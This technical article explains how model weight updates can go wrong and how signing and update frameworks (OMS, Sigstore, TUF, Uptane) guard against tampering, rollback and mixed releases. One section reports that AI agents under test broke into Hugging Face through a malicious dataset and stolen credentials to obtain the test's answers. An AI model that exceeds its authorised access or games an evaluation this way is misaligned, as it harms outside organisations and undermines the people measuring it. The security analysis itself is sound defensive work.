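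vLLM has a standard procedure for this, which Hao, Hegde and colleagues, in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, describe. After the two sides have set up a connection, every update has three phases. The trainer tells the server to begin, sends as many chunks as it needs, and tells the server to finish. Finishing includes any remaining processing, such as quantizing the new weights.

In the vLLM code for this procedure, the server first sets aside a layer's current tensors and puts empty placeholders in their place. It collects the layer's new weights as chunks arrive, and once it has them all, it processes them and copies the result into the old tensors' memory. In the finishing phase, if a layer has received no weights, the server restores the old tensors and logs the warning "Failed to load weights". If a layer has received only some of its weights, the server processes it anyway and records this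 only in its most detailed log, because some layers contain padding that no checkpoint fills.

An update that lacks layer 24 can therefore finish normally and leave a model with 24 new layers and one old one. The old layer is harder to spot than a random one because it worked well in the previous version. A note in the code shows that the developers intend to make one of vLLM's update methods refuse an update if a required name is missing. The required names are those in the original checkpoint, minus a list of exceptions. This would apply the completeness test before any weights change.

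Results from old and new weights can also mix in the server's working memory. While a language model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for the text so far in the KV cache. After an update, the cache still holds results computed with the old weights. Hao and colleagues describe a mode that pauses unfinished answers during the update and resumes them afterwards. The user chooses whether to keep the cache or have the new model recompute it. SGLang clears the cache by default.

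SGLang also accepts a version label with each update, but the label is optional and only records the sender's name for the weights. Its engine for image-generating models handles loading failures more carefully. If any component fails to load, the engine reloads the original weights for the components it has already changed, and reports an error if that fails too.

### The SkyRL fault

An older update path in SkyRL, an open-source reinforcement learning library, ran all three phases for every chunk. In *Fix silent MoE corruption in the legacy multi-chunk weight sync*, jamesbraza (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models produced gibberish after the first update, and attributes this to the repeated finishing phase.

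Suppose a 25-layer model arrives in five chunks of five layers. After loading each chunk, the server finds that the other 20 layers received nothing in that chunk, puts their old tensors back, and issues a warning for each one. One update would therefore produce 100 warnings.

A maintainer of the library, erictang000, was not convinced. He had trained a large model, GLM 4.7, with only an earlier repair in place, and it seemed to work even though its updates certainly had more than one chunk. He asked when the output would become garbled. jamesbraza answered that the damage grows with the number of chunks, which was low in that example because the trainer and the server shared GPUs. He maintained that the model was still being corrupted, that the damage would build up over many updates, and that he had shown corruption in GLM 4.7 elsewhere.

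The maintainer's question is reasonable, because restoring absent layers does not by itself explain gibberish. For layers absent from a chunk, the server restores the tensors it saved when that chunk began. When the second chunk begins, layers 0 to 4 already have their new weights, so the server saves and restores those. After the fifth chunk, all 25 layers should be up to date.

vLLM's present code suggests a different culprit, a chunk that ends in the middle of a layer. The first chunk brings half the layer's weights, and the finishing phase processes the layer as if the rest were padding. The next chunk begins with an empty placeholder and brings only the other half, so the first half is lost. More chunks mean more such cuts, which fits jamesbraza's answer, and layers with many experts are large and therefore more likely to be cut. This is only an inference from the code, but it would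 explain how both men could be right about what they saw.

The proposed repair works under either explanation. The trainer begins the update once, sends all the chunks, and finishes once. jamesbraza also added a test that sends an update in several chunks and fails if the server logs any "Failed to load weights" warning.

### Delta updates and the exact base version

A delta update is incomplete on purpose, so the receiver cannot treat missing weights as an error. Whether the updated model is correct also depends on the weights the receiver already has.

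Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) explains why so few stored weights change in a step of reinforcement learning. Near a weight w, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are roughly |w|/128 apart, so rounding discards any change smaller than about |w|/256. For a typical weight of 0.019, that threshold is 0.000074. One training step at a common setting moves the weight by about 0.000003, roughly 25 times too little to change the stored value.

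The sender still has to find the few weights that do change. Hugging Face tried to predict the changes from the training program's statistics, but identified only about 30 per cent of them. A delta built from these predictions would have left out most of the changes, and the receiver could not have noticed. The company's software now compares the weights before and after each step.

A delta can record each change as either the new value, which overwrites the old one, or the exclusive or (XOR) of the old and new values, which has a 1 at each bit where they differ. The receiver applies an XOR delta by flipping those bits. Both methods give the same result on the right base. On the wrong base, overwriting still gives the correct value for every weight in the delta but leaves the other weights unchanged, while XOR can produce values that belong to neither version.

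Suppose an update lowers a weight from 0.0078125 to 0.0077820. The exponent field changes from 01111000 to 01110111 and all seven fraction bits change from 0 to 1, so the XOR pattern has 11 ones. If the receiver has the wrong base and holds 0.015625 in that position, flipping the same 11 bits gives 0.0038910. The receiver's weight falls by about 75 per cent instead of the intended 0.4 per cent.

NVIDIA's *Remote Sparse-Delta vLLM Refit* describes a system that sends weight updates as deltas, using XOR where it can. The trainer and the servers start from the same checkpoint. The trainer keeps a record of the servers' weights and changes it only after every server confirms an update. If a transfer fails partway, the servers are left with a half-applied delta, because they write changes directly over the live weights and keep no copy to restore. Resending the delta would undo the XOR changes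 already applied, since applying an XOR twice restores the old value. The system therefore marks itself as poisoned and refuses further updates until the operator reloads the servers from a known good version.

Hugging Face limits the damage by sending a full snapshot every ten updates. Each file carries a version number, but the simplified code in the company's post applies a delta without checking that number against the receiver's own. A receiver running exactly that code could miss delta 12, apply delta 13 and keep some outdated weights until the snapshot at 20.

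verl's *Delta Weight Sync* documents a similar feature in another reinforcement-learning library. About 1 to 3 per cent of the bytes change at each step. The receiver verifies a checksum for each transfer, stops with an error if it does not match, and otherwise overwrites the changed weights in place. This needs little extra memory however large the model is. For a model with 72 billion weights, an update took 12.0 seconds, compared with 36.9 for sending everything.

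The developers tested the feature by training a seven-billion-weight model for 200 steps, and none of the 400 transfers failed its checksum. This is weak evidence of safety, because the checksum had no errors to catch and a fault rate as high as one in 130 could still produce 400 clean transfers. The checksum also covers only the data in transit, so a correct delta applied to the wrong base would pass. Two other results are more informative. The model's scores followed those of a run with full updates, and after the developers applied one delta and reversed it with another, the model gave exactly the same answers as before.

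The publisher can protect the robot from these errors by adding two more hashes to the manifest, one of the base weights and one of the finished result. The robot hashes its current weights first, and refuses the delta from version 8 to version 9 if it is still running version 7. If the base matches, it applies the delta to a copy and checks the hash of the result. This takes a few seconds at most for a small vision model. A training cluster that updates a huge model every few minutes has more reason to avoid the extra work and memory.

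### Reading the weights back

The most direct way to find loading errors is to compare the weights in memory with those in the file. le-czs (2026), in *[vllm, checkpoint] feat* proposes such a check for verl. The check reads the weights back from vLLM after the first transfer, accounts for fused and tied tensors, and reports any that are missing, unexpected or different. In a trial on a three-billion-weight language model, it compared 435 tensors and found no discrepancies.

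The program converts each tensor from the original checkpoint to the number format of the loaded one and requires every value to be identical. This comparison works only when a single GPU holds the whole model, and by default it runs only after the first transfer, because training soon changes the weights. A robot's model stays the same between updates, so the robot could repeat the comparison at every start.

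Reading the weights back can find errors that a list of their names would miss, such as a separate vLLM fault that jamesbraza describes. In some configurations, vLLM swaps the two halves of a tensor in each expert layer after loading, because the code that does the arithmetic expects them in that order. If a later update writes the halves in the original order and nothing swaps them again, the model breaks down, even though no weight is missing and every shape is correct.

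However, the check can be wrong. To compare a fused block with the file, it needs its own description of which part goes where. If it uses the loader's description, it will repeat the loader's mistakes. An automated review of le-czs's code found that the main program did not wait for the results of the comparison, so it would have ignored a failure.

A device that can't compare every weight can compare a random sample. If a fraction p of the weights is wrong, a sample of k weights contains at least one wrong weight with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When one layer in 25 holds random numbers, p is about 0.04, and a sample of 100 weights finds the fault 98 per cent of the time. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss a single damaged weight among 50 million. NVIDIA's delta system can check samples from each transfer, but its example settings set the number of samples to zero.

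### An adapter on the wrong base model

An adapter raises the same problem as a delta, because both depend on weights they do not contain. Suppose the publisher trains an adapter BA on a base matrix W, and the robot adds it to a different matrix W′. For an input x, the layer should compute (W + BA)x but instead computes (W′ + BA)x. The difference is (W′ − W)x, so the layer's error depends on how much the two base matrices differ. Each later layer then receives incorrect input from the one before it.

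If the two base models are similar, the adapter may still do most of what the publisher intended. Engineers often rely on this when they train an adapter on a full-precision model and use it with a quantized copy. Two versions of the robot's vision model could differ much more, for example if the publisher retrained the second from scratch. The shapes would still match, so the loader would load the adapter without reporting an error.

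A common adapter format records the base model's name, but the weights can change while the name stays the same. Including the base model's hash in the manifest would let the robot check that it has the right weights. The robot also has to check that the whole adapter arrived. HollowMan6 (2026) reports that one update path relied on every adapter fitting in a single transfer, so a server could receive a request to load an adapter with some of its tensors missing. In the common design, B is zero before training. If the loader fills only A and leaves B at zero, BA is also zero, and that layer behaves as if it had no adapter.

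### A mismatched tokenizer

A language model uses each number from its tokenizer to pick a row from a table of weights called the embedding matrix. Row 8,214 might represent "brake". If a new tokenizer has one extra piece near the start of its list and one fewer at the end, "brake" becomes 8,215 and the model looks up the next row, which might represent "bread". Almost every word shifts in the same way, so the output is nonsense even though the weights are complete and the table is the right size.

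Small mismatches are more dangerous because most text still works. A publisher might add ten special markers to the end of the tokenizer's list and send the new tokenizer with the old weights. Developers often round the embedding matrix up to a convenient size, so the ten new numbers may point to spare, untrained rows. The model then behaves normally until one of the markers appears. NVIDIA's *Add New Models* includes a program that finds rows that are probably untrained by searching for values that are close to zero or nearly identical. It would miss a shifted list like the one with "brake" and "bread", because every row that list points to is well trained.

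Comparing the number of tokens with the number of rows would not catch that shift either. The dependable check is to compare the tokenizer's hash with the one the publisher recorded for these weights. The robot's list of object names needs the same check, because one shifted entry turns "kerb" into "bicycle". All these checks rely on the manifest, so the robot also needs to verify that the manifest came from the publisher.

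## Signing a model and checking who released it

Many download pages show a file's hash next to the link, but an intruder who can replace the file on the server can usually replace the hash as well. An unsigned manifest has the same weakness. A signature avoids this problem as long as the publisher keeps the private key off that server.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), so an intruder on its servers could reach many devices. In July 2026, a system of AI agents broke in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploaded data. The agents then collected credentials and reached several internal clusters over a weekend. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models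 were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills internally, and they broke in to find the test's answers.

Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on its site), and it checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. OpenAI's statement describes the theft of test solutions from a production database and does not mention any change to hosted models. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face also found no unauthorized commits, and no database writes from the machines it examined, but points out that such findings do not prove the attacker was unable to write.

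The findings are reassuring, but users had to trust the breached company to report them accurately. If a model's publisher had signed it with a key that Hugging Face never held, anyone could have checked their own copy without waiting for the investigation.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the format that Maruseac and colleagues presented in June 2025, uses a signed manifest. Suppose the delivery robot also has a small language model for answering customers' questions. Its manifest might contain these entries, with invented and shortened hashes:

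| File | Contents | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|---|
| model-00001.safetensors | First half of the weights | 9c41…e07b |
| model-00002.safetensors | Second half of the weights | 51fa…3d92 |
| config.json | Number and size of the layers | e8b0…774c |
| tokenizer.json | Pieces of text and their numbers | 07d3…a1f5 |
| chat_template.jinja | Markers around the user's words | b26e…5c08 |

The signing program makes the list by hashing each file, then puts the list into a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always produce the same bytes to sign. It writes the result as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, which implements OMS, the statement contains each file's path and hash, along with a label for the type of claim.

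The program signs the statement and stores it with its signature in an envelope, which keeps the two together in one file. A bundle wraps the envelope and adds whatever the device needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes these layers and shows the finished bundle as a small file called model.sig. The publisher ships this file alongside the model without changing the model's own files, so OMS works with any weight format, including safetensors.

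When the model arrives, the robot first checks that the statement's signature is valid and comes from the expected signer, because otherwise it can't trust the list of hashes in the statement. It then computes the hash of each model file on its disk and rejects the model if any file is missing or doesn't match the list. Red Hat demonstrates this by signing the whole folder of an IBM language model, deleting config.json and verifying again. The second check fails even though the weights are intact.

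The robot should also reject any file that is not on the list. Otherwise, a loader that searches a folder for adapters could load one that nobody signed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, suggests that model hubs reject uploads with such extra files.

Publishers could instead sign each file separately, but then someone could combine last year's tokenizer with this year's weights and every signature would still be valid. Signing a single archive of all the files would prevent this, but, as Red Hat notes, changing one configuration file would then mean signing and distributing many gigabytes again. A signed list avoids both problems and lets users verify only some of the files, which is useful when a hub offers the same weights in several formats.

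The best time to sign a model is as soon as training and conversion finish. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could otherwise change the model between the end of training and its publication. It recommends adding another signature at publication, and asks users to verify the signatures right after downloading the model and again just before loading it into memory.

### A fixed key pair

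The simplest arrangement uses one key pair for years. Every robot leaves the factory with the public key, so it can check a signature without a network connection. This suits a company that makes both the robots and their models.

If a thief copies the private key, every robot will accept whatever the thief signs. A signature alone carries no reliable date, so a robot can't distinguish models the publisher signed before the theft from models the thief signed afterwards. The publisher has to replace the public key in each robot, and a robot without a connection will keep accepting models signed with the stolen key until someone replaces its public key.

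An order to replace a stolen signing key also needs a signature that the thief can't make. A careful publisher therefore installs a second public key at the factory and keeps the matching private key offline in a safe. The model-signing software can also use a private key inside special hardware, which makes the key hard to copy but may not stop an intruder on the signing server from using it.

### Certificates

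A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person or organisation for a set period. A certificate authority issues it after checking the name. The robot stores the authority's certificate, called the root, and receives the publisher's certificate in the bundle. The robot then checks that the authority signed the publisher's certificate, directly or through a chain of intermediate certificates, and that the publisher's key signed the manifest.

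All of this works offline. The publisher can change its signing key every year without changing anything on the robots, because they only need the root.

After a theft, the authority can revoke the certificate by adding it to a list of certificates for devices to refuse. An offline robot does not receive the list, so it will accept the thief's models until the certificate expires, and it needs a correct clock to notice the expiry. Expiry can also block good models. If the certificate expired in June, the robot would reject a model that the publisher properly signed in May, unless the bundle contains trustworthy evidence of the signing date. A date written by the publisher isn't enough, because a thief could write an earlier one.

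A publisher can also sign its own certificate. Since no authority vouches for the certificate, the robot has to receive it in advance, so it works much like a fixed key. Red Hat notes that many organisations discourage self-signed certificates.

Attackers can break into certificate authorities too. A 2011 attack on one of them, DigiNotar, led to public logs where website owners can look for certificates wrongly issued in their name. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, applies the same idea to software and now to models.

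### Sigstore's short-lived keys and public log

With Sigstore, the publisher has no long-term private key to protect. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe the procedure:

1. The publisher's computer creates a temporary key pair.
2. The publisher logs in to an account with an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the login.
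3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the temporary public key to the account. It is typically valid for ten minutes.
4. The computer signs the manifest with the temporary private key.
5. It sends the signature, the certificate and the manifest's hash to Sigstore's public log, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or remove old ones.
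6. The log returns a proof that it contains the entry, and the computer can discard the private key.

The log is a hash tree, so the proof is short even when the log has many millions of entries. The publisher puts the proof in the bundle with the certificate.

A robot can check such a bundle offline if it has the public keys of Sigstore's authority and log. It verifies the certificate, the signature and the proof, then checks that the time of the log entry falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. The certificate will almost always have expired by the time the robot receives it, but the check only requires that it was valid when the publisher used it. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured about 6 milliseconds for everything except hashing the files.

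While offline, the robot can't check whether the publisher has since disowned the entry or whether Sigstore's own keys have changed. Since the robot may need to check signatures for ten years, its maker has to plan how to deliver new keys to it.

A stolen temporary key is of little use, because after ten minutes the thief can no longer obtain a log entry with an acceptable time. Stealing the publisher's account is more effective, because the thief can then request a new certificate, sign a harmful model and enter it in the log. The model will pass all the robot's checks.

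The log does make the theft visible. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* goes further and presents the log as a way to ensure that a rogue insider cannot release models in the company's name. Meiklejohn and colleagues claim less, comparing it to the log for website certificates, which lets the owner detect false entries but does not prevent them. They say the protection depends on publishers watching for signatures they did not intend.

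The harmful model enters the log within seconds, and a robot could install it that night, before anyone at the company has checked the log. A robot with a connection could reduce the risk by waiting a day after the logged time and then checking whether the publisher has raised an alarm. Waiting helps only if someone watches the log, and it would also delay urgent repairs.

The log is most useful against an attacker who wants to harm one customer unnoticed. Without a log, someone with the signing key could prepare a special model for a single robot, and no one else would see the signature. If robots reject any model that lacks a proof from the log, the attacker has to leave a public record that the publisher can find.

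A fixed key with a spare, or a certificate authority run by the company, is probably better for the delivery robots than Sigstore. The robots have one publisher and may spend long periods offline, and Sigstore would add outside keys to maintain. Sigstore makes more sense for public models, which come from thousands of publishers who would otherwise each have to guard a private key for years. OMS uses the same manifest and bundle for all these methods, so a publisher can switch methods without redesigning its updates.

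### Naming the expected signer

Anyone can create a key pair, and anyone with a suitable online account can obtain a certificate from Sigstore, so an attacker can produce a valid signature. A valid signature is useful only when the device checks the signer against a name or key it already had.

The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a case where this comparison would have helped. OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Attackers uploaded an imitation under the account name "Open-OSS" instead of "openai", copied the original's description and added a program that stole data from Windows computers. The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. It showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that number.

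If the attackers had signed their files, checking that the signature was valid would not have been enough to reject them. The program would also have had to check that the signer was OpenAI. It has to match the identity exactly, because a rule that accepts any name containing "openai" would also accept an account called "openai-models" that belongs to someone else.

In the introduction by Maruseac and colleagues, the command for verifying a Sigstore signature takes both the signer's identity and the identity provider. The provider matters because two providers could give the same name to different people. The introduction's certificate example is less strict and specifies only the root certificate. This is safe if the root belongs to a company's private authority that issues certificates only to the team that releases models. With a public authority, the same check could accept a signature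 from any of its customers.

With a fixed key, the robot has to check the signature using the public key from the factory, not the copy included in the bundle. If its program used the bundled copy by mistake, an attacker could replace the model, the signature and the key together, and the check would protect the robot no better than a hash on the download page.

People who download models from a hub have no factory to tell them which signer to expect. They need to get the signer's name from somewhere other than the model's page, such as the publisher's own website, because whoever controls the page can write any name there. The right signer may also be hard to identify when several people have worked on a model. Quantized copies often come from someone other than the original publisher, and Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can validly sign an altered copy. The signature identifies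 the converter but does not show that the copy is a faithful conversion of the original weights. The robot's publisher avoids this problem by doing the conversion itself and signing the finished files.

### The case for signing open models

In a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that practical defences against supply-chain attacks are needed now. They cite impersonations of well-known organisations, more than a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, and the discovery of 1,681 exposed access tokens for the site. An attacker with a token could upload a model under the token owner's name, and some owners have access to hundreds of models.

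They consider such attacks difficult, if not impossible, to prevent by technical means, because many rely on deceiving people. They propose making the attacks detectable. Publishers would sign each model through Sigstore, and hubs would make signing the default for uploads.

The paper acknowledges three objections: open models may have more urgent problems, the tools may still be changing too quickly, and any workable solution may add too much overhead. It addresses the third with measurements on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. Hashing the 30 GB of files for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, took about one second, and hashing the 2.3 TB for the largest model in the same family took 32 minutes. The signing steps added about half a second in each case.

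The one-second result is probably too favourable for a device that has just started. It implies reading almost 30 GB per second, which is faster than most disks, and according to the paper the operating system could supply some of the data from memory. For a model too large for memory, the hashing time includes reading from disk. Even so, hashing a 1 TB file took only 13 minutes, compared with 69 minutes to write it, so the time needed is a weak reason not to sign a model.

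The authors answer the objection about changing tools by arguing that hubs can add signing without waiting for every machine-learning library to do so. They suggest that a hub could also act as the identity provider, since publishers already log in to it. This would be convenient but would weaken the protection. An intruder who took over the hub's login system might be able to obtain certificates in any publisher's name, then replace a model and sign the replacement. The log would still record the false signature, but again only a publisher who was checking it would notice. Given the intrusion at Hugging Face, an identity provider separate from the hub seems safer.

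The paper also admits that a signature gives no information about what a model does or how its publisher made it.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Earlier attempts at signing had little success. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2 per cent of models used this option. The Python Package Index, the main public source of Python software, dropped support for similar signatures, partly because few people used them and many could not be verified. By contrast, Maven Central, a collection of Java software, requires signatures before it will publish a package. This suggests that adoption depends more on a hub's rules than on whether a signing tool is available.

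*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the model-signing software in April 2025. It noted that public hubs did not show whether an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained. Sigstore's announcement proposed that hubs verify signatures on upload, sign models that arrive without one, and display the result. Users could then verify a model themselves or rely on the hub. The second option saves effort, but an intruder who can alter the hub's pages can also display a false result.

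NVIDIA was the first large publisher to adopt OMS. According to its own account in the Coalition for Secure AI's guidance, every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature. NVIDIA describes the change to its publishing process as seamless, but gives no figure for how many customers check the signatures. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, reported that Google was still at the prototype stage.

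The guidance, which the Coalition's governing board approved in September 2025, recommends OMS and sets out three levels of maturity. At the lowest level, an organisation signs each model as a whole to show who released it and that it has not changed. At the middle level, signatures also link a model to the models and data it came from. The highest level adds detailed records of how developers built and tested the model, and automatic rules about which models may run. A robot needs at least the lowest level before it can safely accept updates from a server that someone else might control.

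Model signing eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model, as the guidance claims, but only for devices that verify that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* reported that this verification was still manual on AI servers in 2026.

Even a device that does all this can still receive last year's model from a compromised distributor, because the signature on it remains valid.

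## Blocking old, withheld and mixed updates

Suppose the delivery robot runs release 42, which contains a vision model and a planner, the program that chooses a path from the model's output. Release 42 fixed a fault in release 41 that made the model fail to detect low bollards in snow. The publisher has just issued release 43, which fixes a similar fault with parked bicycles. Release 43 also changes the unit of distance to centimetres, both in the vision model's output and in the input the planner expects.

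The publisher signed all three releases with the same key, so an attacker who controls the download server can do harm without forging anything. Offering the robot release 41 is a rollback attack, which brings back the bollard fault. Presenting release 42 as the newest is a freeze attack, which leaves the robot with the bicycle fault. Sending the weights from release 43 with the planner from release 42 is a mix-and-match attack. The new model outputs distances in centimetres but the old planner expects metres, so it treats a bollard three metres away as 300 metres away.

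A signature check does not use the date or the installed version, so the signature on release 41 is still valid. The check cannot detect a freeze attack, because the robot receives only files it already has. The mixed release passes if the weights and the planner have separate signed manifests. A single manifest for both would expose the old planner, because its hash would not match, but a shared manifest is awkward when two companies supply the parts and release them at different times.

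Comparing an update's version number with the installed one stops the simplest rollback, but the installed version is not always the right one to compare with. An early specification of The Update Framework (TUF) sets the stricter goal of preventing attackers from making a device install anything older than the newest version it had previously found to be available. Suppose the robot has received the signed manifest for release 43, but its battery runs out during the download. It should then reject any claim that release 42 is the newest, even though it still runs release 42. It therefore has to store the highest version it has found as well as the one it installed.

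### The four roles in The Update Framework

TUF replaces the single manifest with four signed files and assigns each to a separate role, which is a person, team or machine with its own keys. Uptane, the standard for road vehicles, uses the same four roles and describes them in detail.

| Role | What it signs | What this mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Further use of a stolen key after its replacement |
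| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the files to install | Altered or substituted files |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Mix-and-match attacks |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the newest snapshot file | Freeze attacks |

Each file also has its own version number and expiry date. The robot keeps the latest valid copy of each file and rejects any copy that arrives later with a lower version number, which stops rollback.

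The targets role can delegate, meaning that it lets another party sign for some of the files. Suppose the publisher signs a targets file for the weights and the planner's supplier signs another for the planner. The robot then looks for an update as follows:

1. It checks for a newer root file, so that it has the current public keys.
2. It downloads the timestamp file, which gives the newest snapshot's number, 88, and its hash.
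3. It downloads snapshot 88, which lists version 43 of both targets files.
4. It downloads the two targets files and checks their signatures and version numbers.
5. It downloads the weights and the planner, and compares their sizes and hashes with the targets files.

If an attacker sends the targets file for release 41 in place of the current one, the robot rejects it at step 4 because snapshot 88 lists version 43. The old planner in the mixed release fails at the same step. The attacker could instead resend a complete old set, including its timestamp and snapshot files, but the robot would reject it at step 2 because the timestamp's version number is lower than the one it stored.

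Yesterday's timestamp file is harder to reject. It is genuine, matches yesterday's other files, and is no older than the robot's own copy, so the robot accepts it until it expires. If the publisher signs a new timestamp file every day and makes each one valid for 24 hours, an attacker can hide release 43 for about a day before the robot no longer has a valid timestamp. The timestamp has its own small file so that a machine can sign it every day without using the keys that approve models.

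Even then, the robot can only raise an alarm. According to TUF's specification, someone who can intercept a device's traffic can always prevent an update. TUF protects against freezing by ensuring that the failure is noticed. An operator who sees the alarm can send a technician or let the robot try another network.

### Limiting the damage from a stolen key

A machine has to sign the timestamp every day, so the timestamp key must be on a networked computer. Snapshot keys are often online as well. The publisher needs the root and targets keys only occasionally and can keep them offline, for example on a hardware device in a safe.

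A thief who steals the timestamp key from the online computer can sign new timestamps for an old snapshot. This prolongs a freeze until the snapshot file expires, but it doesn't make the robot install anything it would otherwise reject. If the thief also has the snapshot key, they can sign a false snapshot that lists version 43 of the weights and version 42 of the planner. The robot accepts this mixture because neither version is older than the one it has, though it would still reject release 41. The publisher can prevent such mixtures by listing weights and planner that depend on each other in one targets file, signed offline.

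For the most important roles, TUF can also require several signatures. If a role has n keys and needs k signatures, a thief has to steal k of the keys. When each key has the same independent chance p of theft, the chance that a thief gets enough of them is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from n. With one key and p = 1 per cent, P is 1 per cent. With three keys of which two must sign, it is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03 per cent. The publisher can also lose one of the three and still release updates, which would be impossible if all three had to sign. Most of this gain disappears if two of the keys are on the same laptop, because their thefts are then no longer independent.

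To replace a stolen key, the publisher issues a new root file. Under Uptane's rules, root file N + 1 must be signed by enough of the root keys listed in file N and enough of those listed in file N + 1. A robot that was in storage while the publisher changed keys three times downloads the three new root files in order and checks each against the one before. This lets the publisher revoke any timestamp, snapshot or targets key remotely. But a thief with enough root keys can replace all the other keys, and the publisher would probably have to repair each robot by hand.

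The robot keeps accepting the stolen key until the new root file arrives. An attacker on the network can withhold the root file as easily as release 43, so the root file's expiry date also limits how long a stolen key stays useful.

A thief who has the timestamp key can also exploit the robot's stored version numbers. In a fast-forward attack, the thief signs a timestamp file with the version number two billion. The robot stores that number and then rejects every genuine timestamp as too old. Under Uptane, the device deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files when a new root file replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys.

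### Two repositories for vehicles

Uptane adapts TUF to handle two problems with updating cars. A car's many small computers differ greatly in memory, speed and network access, and some brake or seat controllers can barely check a signature. A manufacturer may also want to send different software to two cars of the same model because their parts differ.

Uptane divides the publisher's server into two repositories. The Image repository holds the files and the signed lists of their hashes. People control it and change it fairly rarely, so its keys can stay offline. The Director repository automatically decides what each car should install and signs those instructions on demand, so its keys must be online.

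Before an update, the car sends the Director a signed report of the software on each of its computers. The Director compares the report with a private inventory, works out which new files are compatible with each other, and signs a list that assigns each file to a particular computer. The Director can also use the installed versions listed in the report to calculate delta updates.

In full verification, a computer checks the root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files from both repositories, then compares both descriptions of each file it will install. The length and hashes must match, and so must the release counter and the list of compatible hardware if the publisher includes them, as Uptane recommends. Someone who has stolen only the Director's keys can't get a forged model installed, because the Image repository has no signed entry for it. An instruction to install release 41 also fails,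 because the release counter would go down.

The comparison protects less well against mix-and-match attacks. A thief with the Director's keys could order a system to install the weights from release 43 but not the planner. Every file in the order would be genuine and newer than the one it replaces.

Weaker computers must do at least partial verification, in which they check the time and the Director's targets file and ignore the Image repository. Uptane forbids over-the-air updates for any computer that can't do this. Every car needs at least one strong computer, called a primary, which does full verification before passing files to the others, called secondaries. The delivery robot might have the same arrangement, with its main computer as the primary and a camera module that runs its own small model as a secondary.

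Uptane also requires each computer to monitor its download speed. Otherwise, an attacker could deliver release 43 so slowly that the download neither finishes nor times out, and the robot would seem to be updating normally.

### What a formal analysis of Uptane found

In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) used software to search the design of Uptane 2.1 for possible attacks. They wrote eight rules the system should never break, such as that a car's computer never moves to an older software version. They defined nine situations, including no attacker, control of the network outside the car, access to the car's internal network, and theft of one or more sets of keys.

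The analysis used one program, Tamarin, to determine which messages an attacker could forge and which the attacker could only record and resend. A second program, Kind 2, then searched within those limits for a sequence of events that broke a rule, or for a proof that none existed. The analysis also covered four of Uptane's optional security features. Testing every combination separately would have taken 9 × 8 × 2⁴ = 1,152 searches, but only 72 were needed because Kind 2 can identify the smallest set of missing features that makes an attack possible.

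They found eleven attacks and count six as new. Three of the six seem to be known attacks that need fewer stolen keys than earlier work assumed. The table shows the results most relevant here, all for secondaries that use partial verification.

| Attack on a secondary | What the attacker needs | What earlier work assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Control of the network, no keys | Director keys and two Image repository keys |
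| Rollback | Access inside the car, Director keys | Also the Image repository's targets keys |
| Software of the attacker's choice | Access inside the car, Director keys | Also the Image repository's targets keys |
| Mix-and-match | Access inside the car, Director keys | The same |
| Incompatible set left installed | Access inside the car, no keys | Not analysed |
| Resending old reports to the Director | Control of the network, no keys | Not analysed |

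The freeze attack works by keeping a computer's clock behind the real time. Expiry dates protect a computer only if its clock is correct, and many car computers receive the time in messages. Suppose a timestamp file expires on 8 June and the last time message arrived on 1 June. If the attacker blocks all later time messages, the clock may still show 1 June on 20 June, so the expired file looks valid. Uptane did not clearly specify what a computer should do when a time message is missing. Its deployment guidance was contradictory: the primary should continue according to one passage, but every computer should stop according to another.

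The weakness of partial verification is more serious. If a forged instruction reaches the primary, the primary finds no matching entry in the Image repository and discards the instruction. But internal car networks usually have no built-in security, so a single hacked computer, such as the entertainment system, may be able to send messages directly to a secondary. A secondary that checks only the Director's signature will accept a forged instruction signed with stolen Director keys and install whatever file it names. The Director's keys have to be online, which makes them easier to steal than the Image repository's.

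An attacker inside the car doesn't need any cryptographic keys to leave its computers with incompatible software. In the robot, an attacker could let the new weights through and block the new planner, which would be enough to make the robot confuse centimetres with metres.

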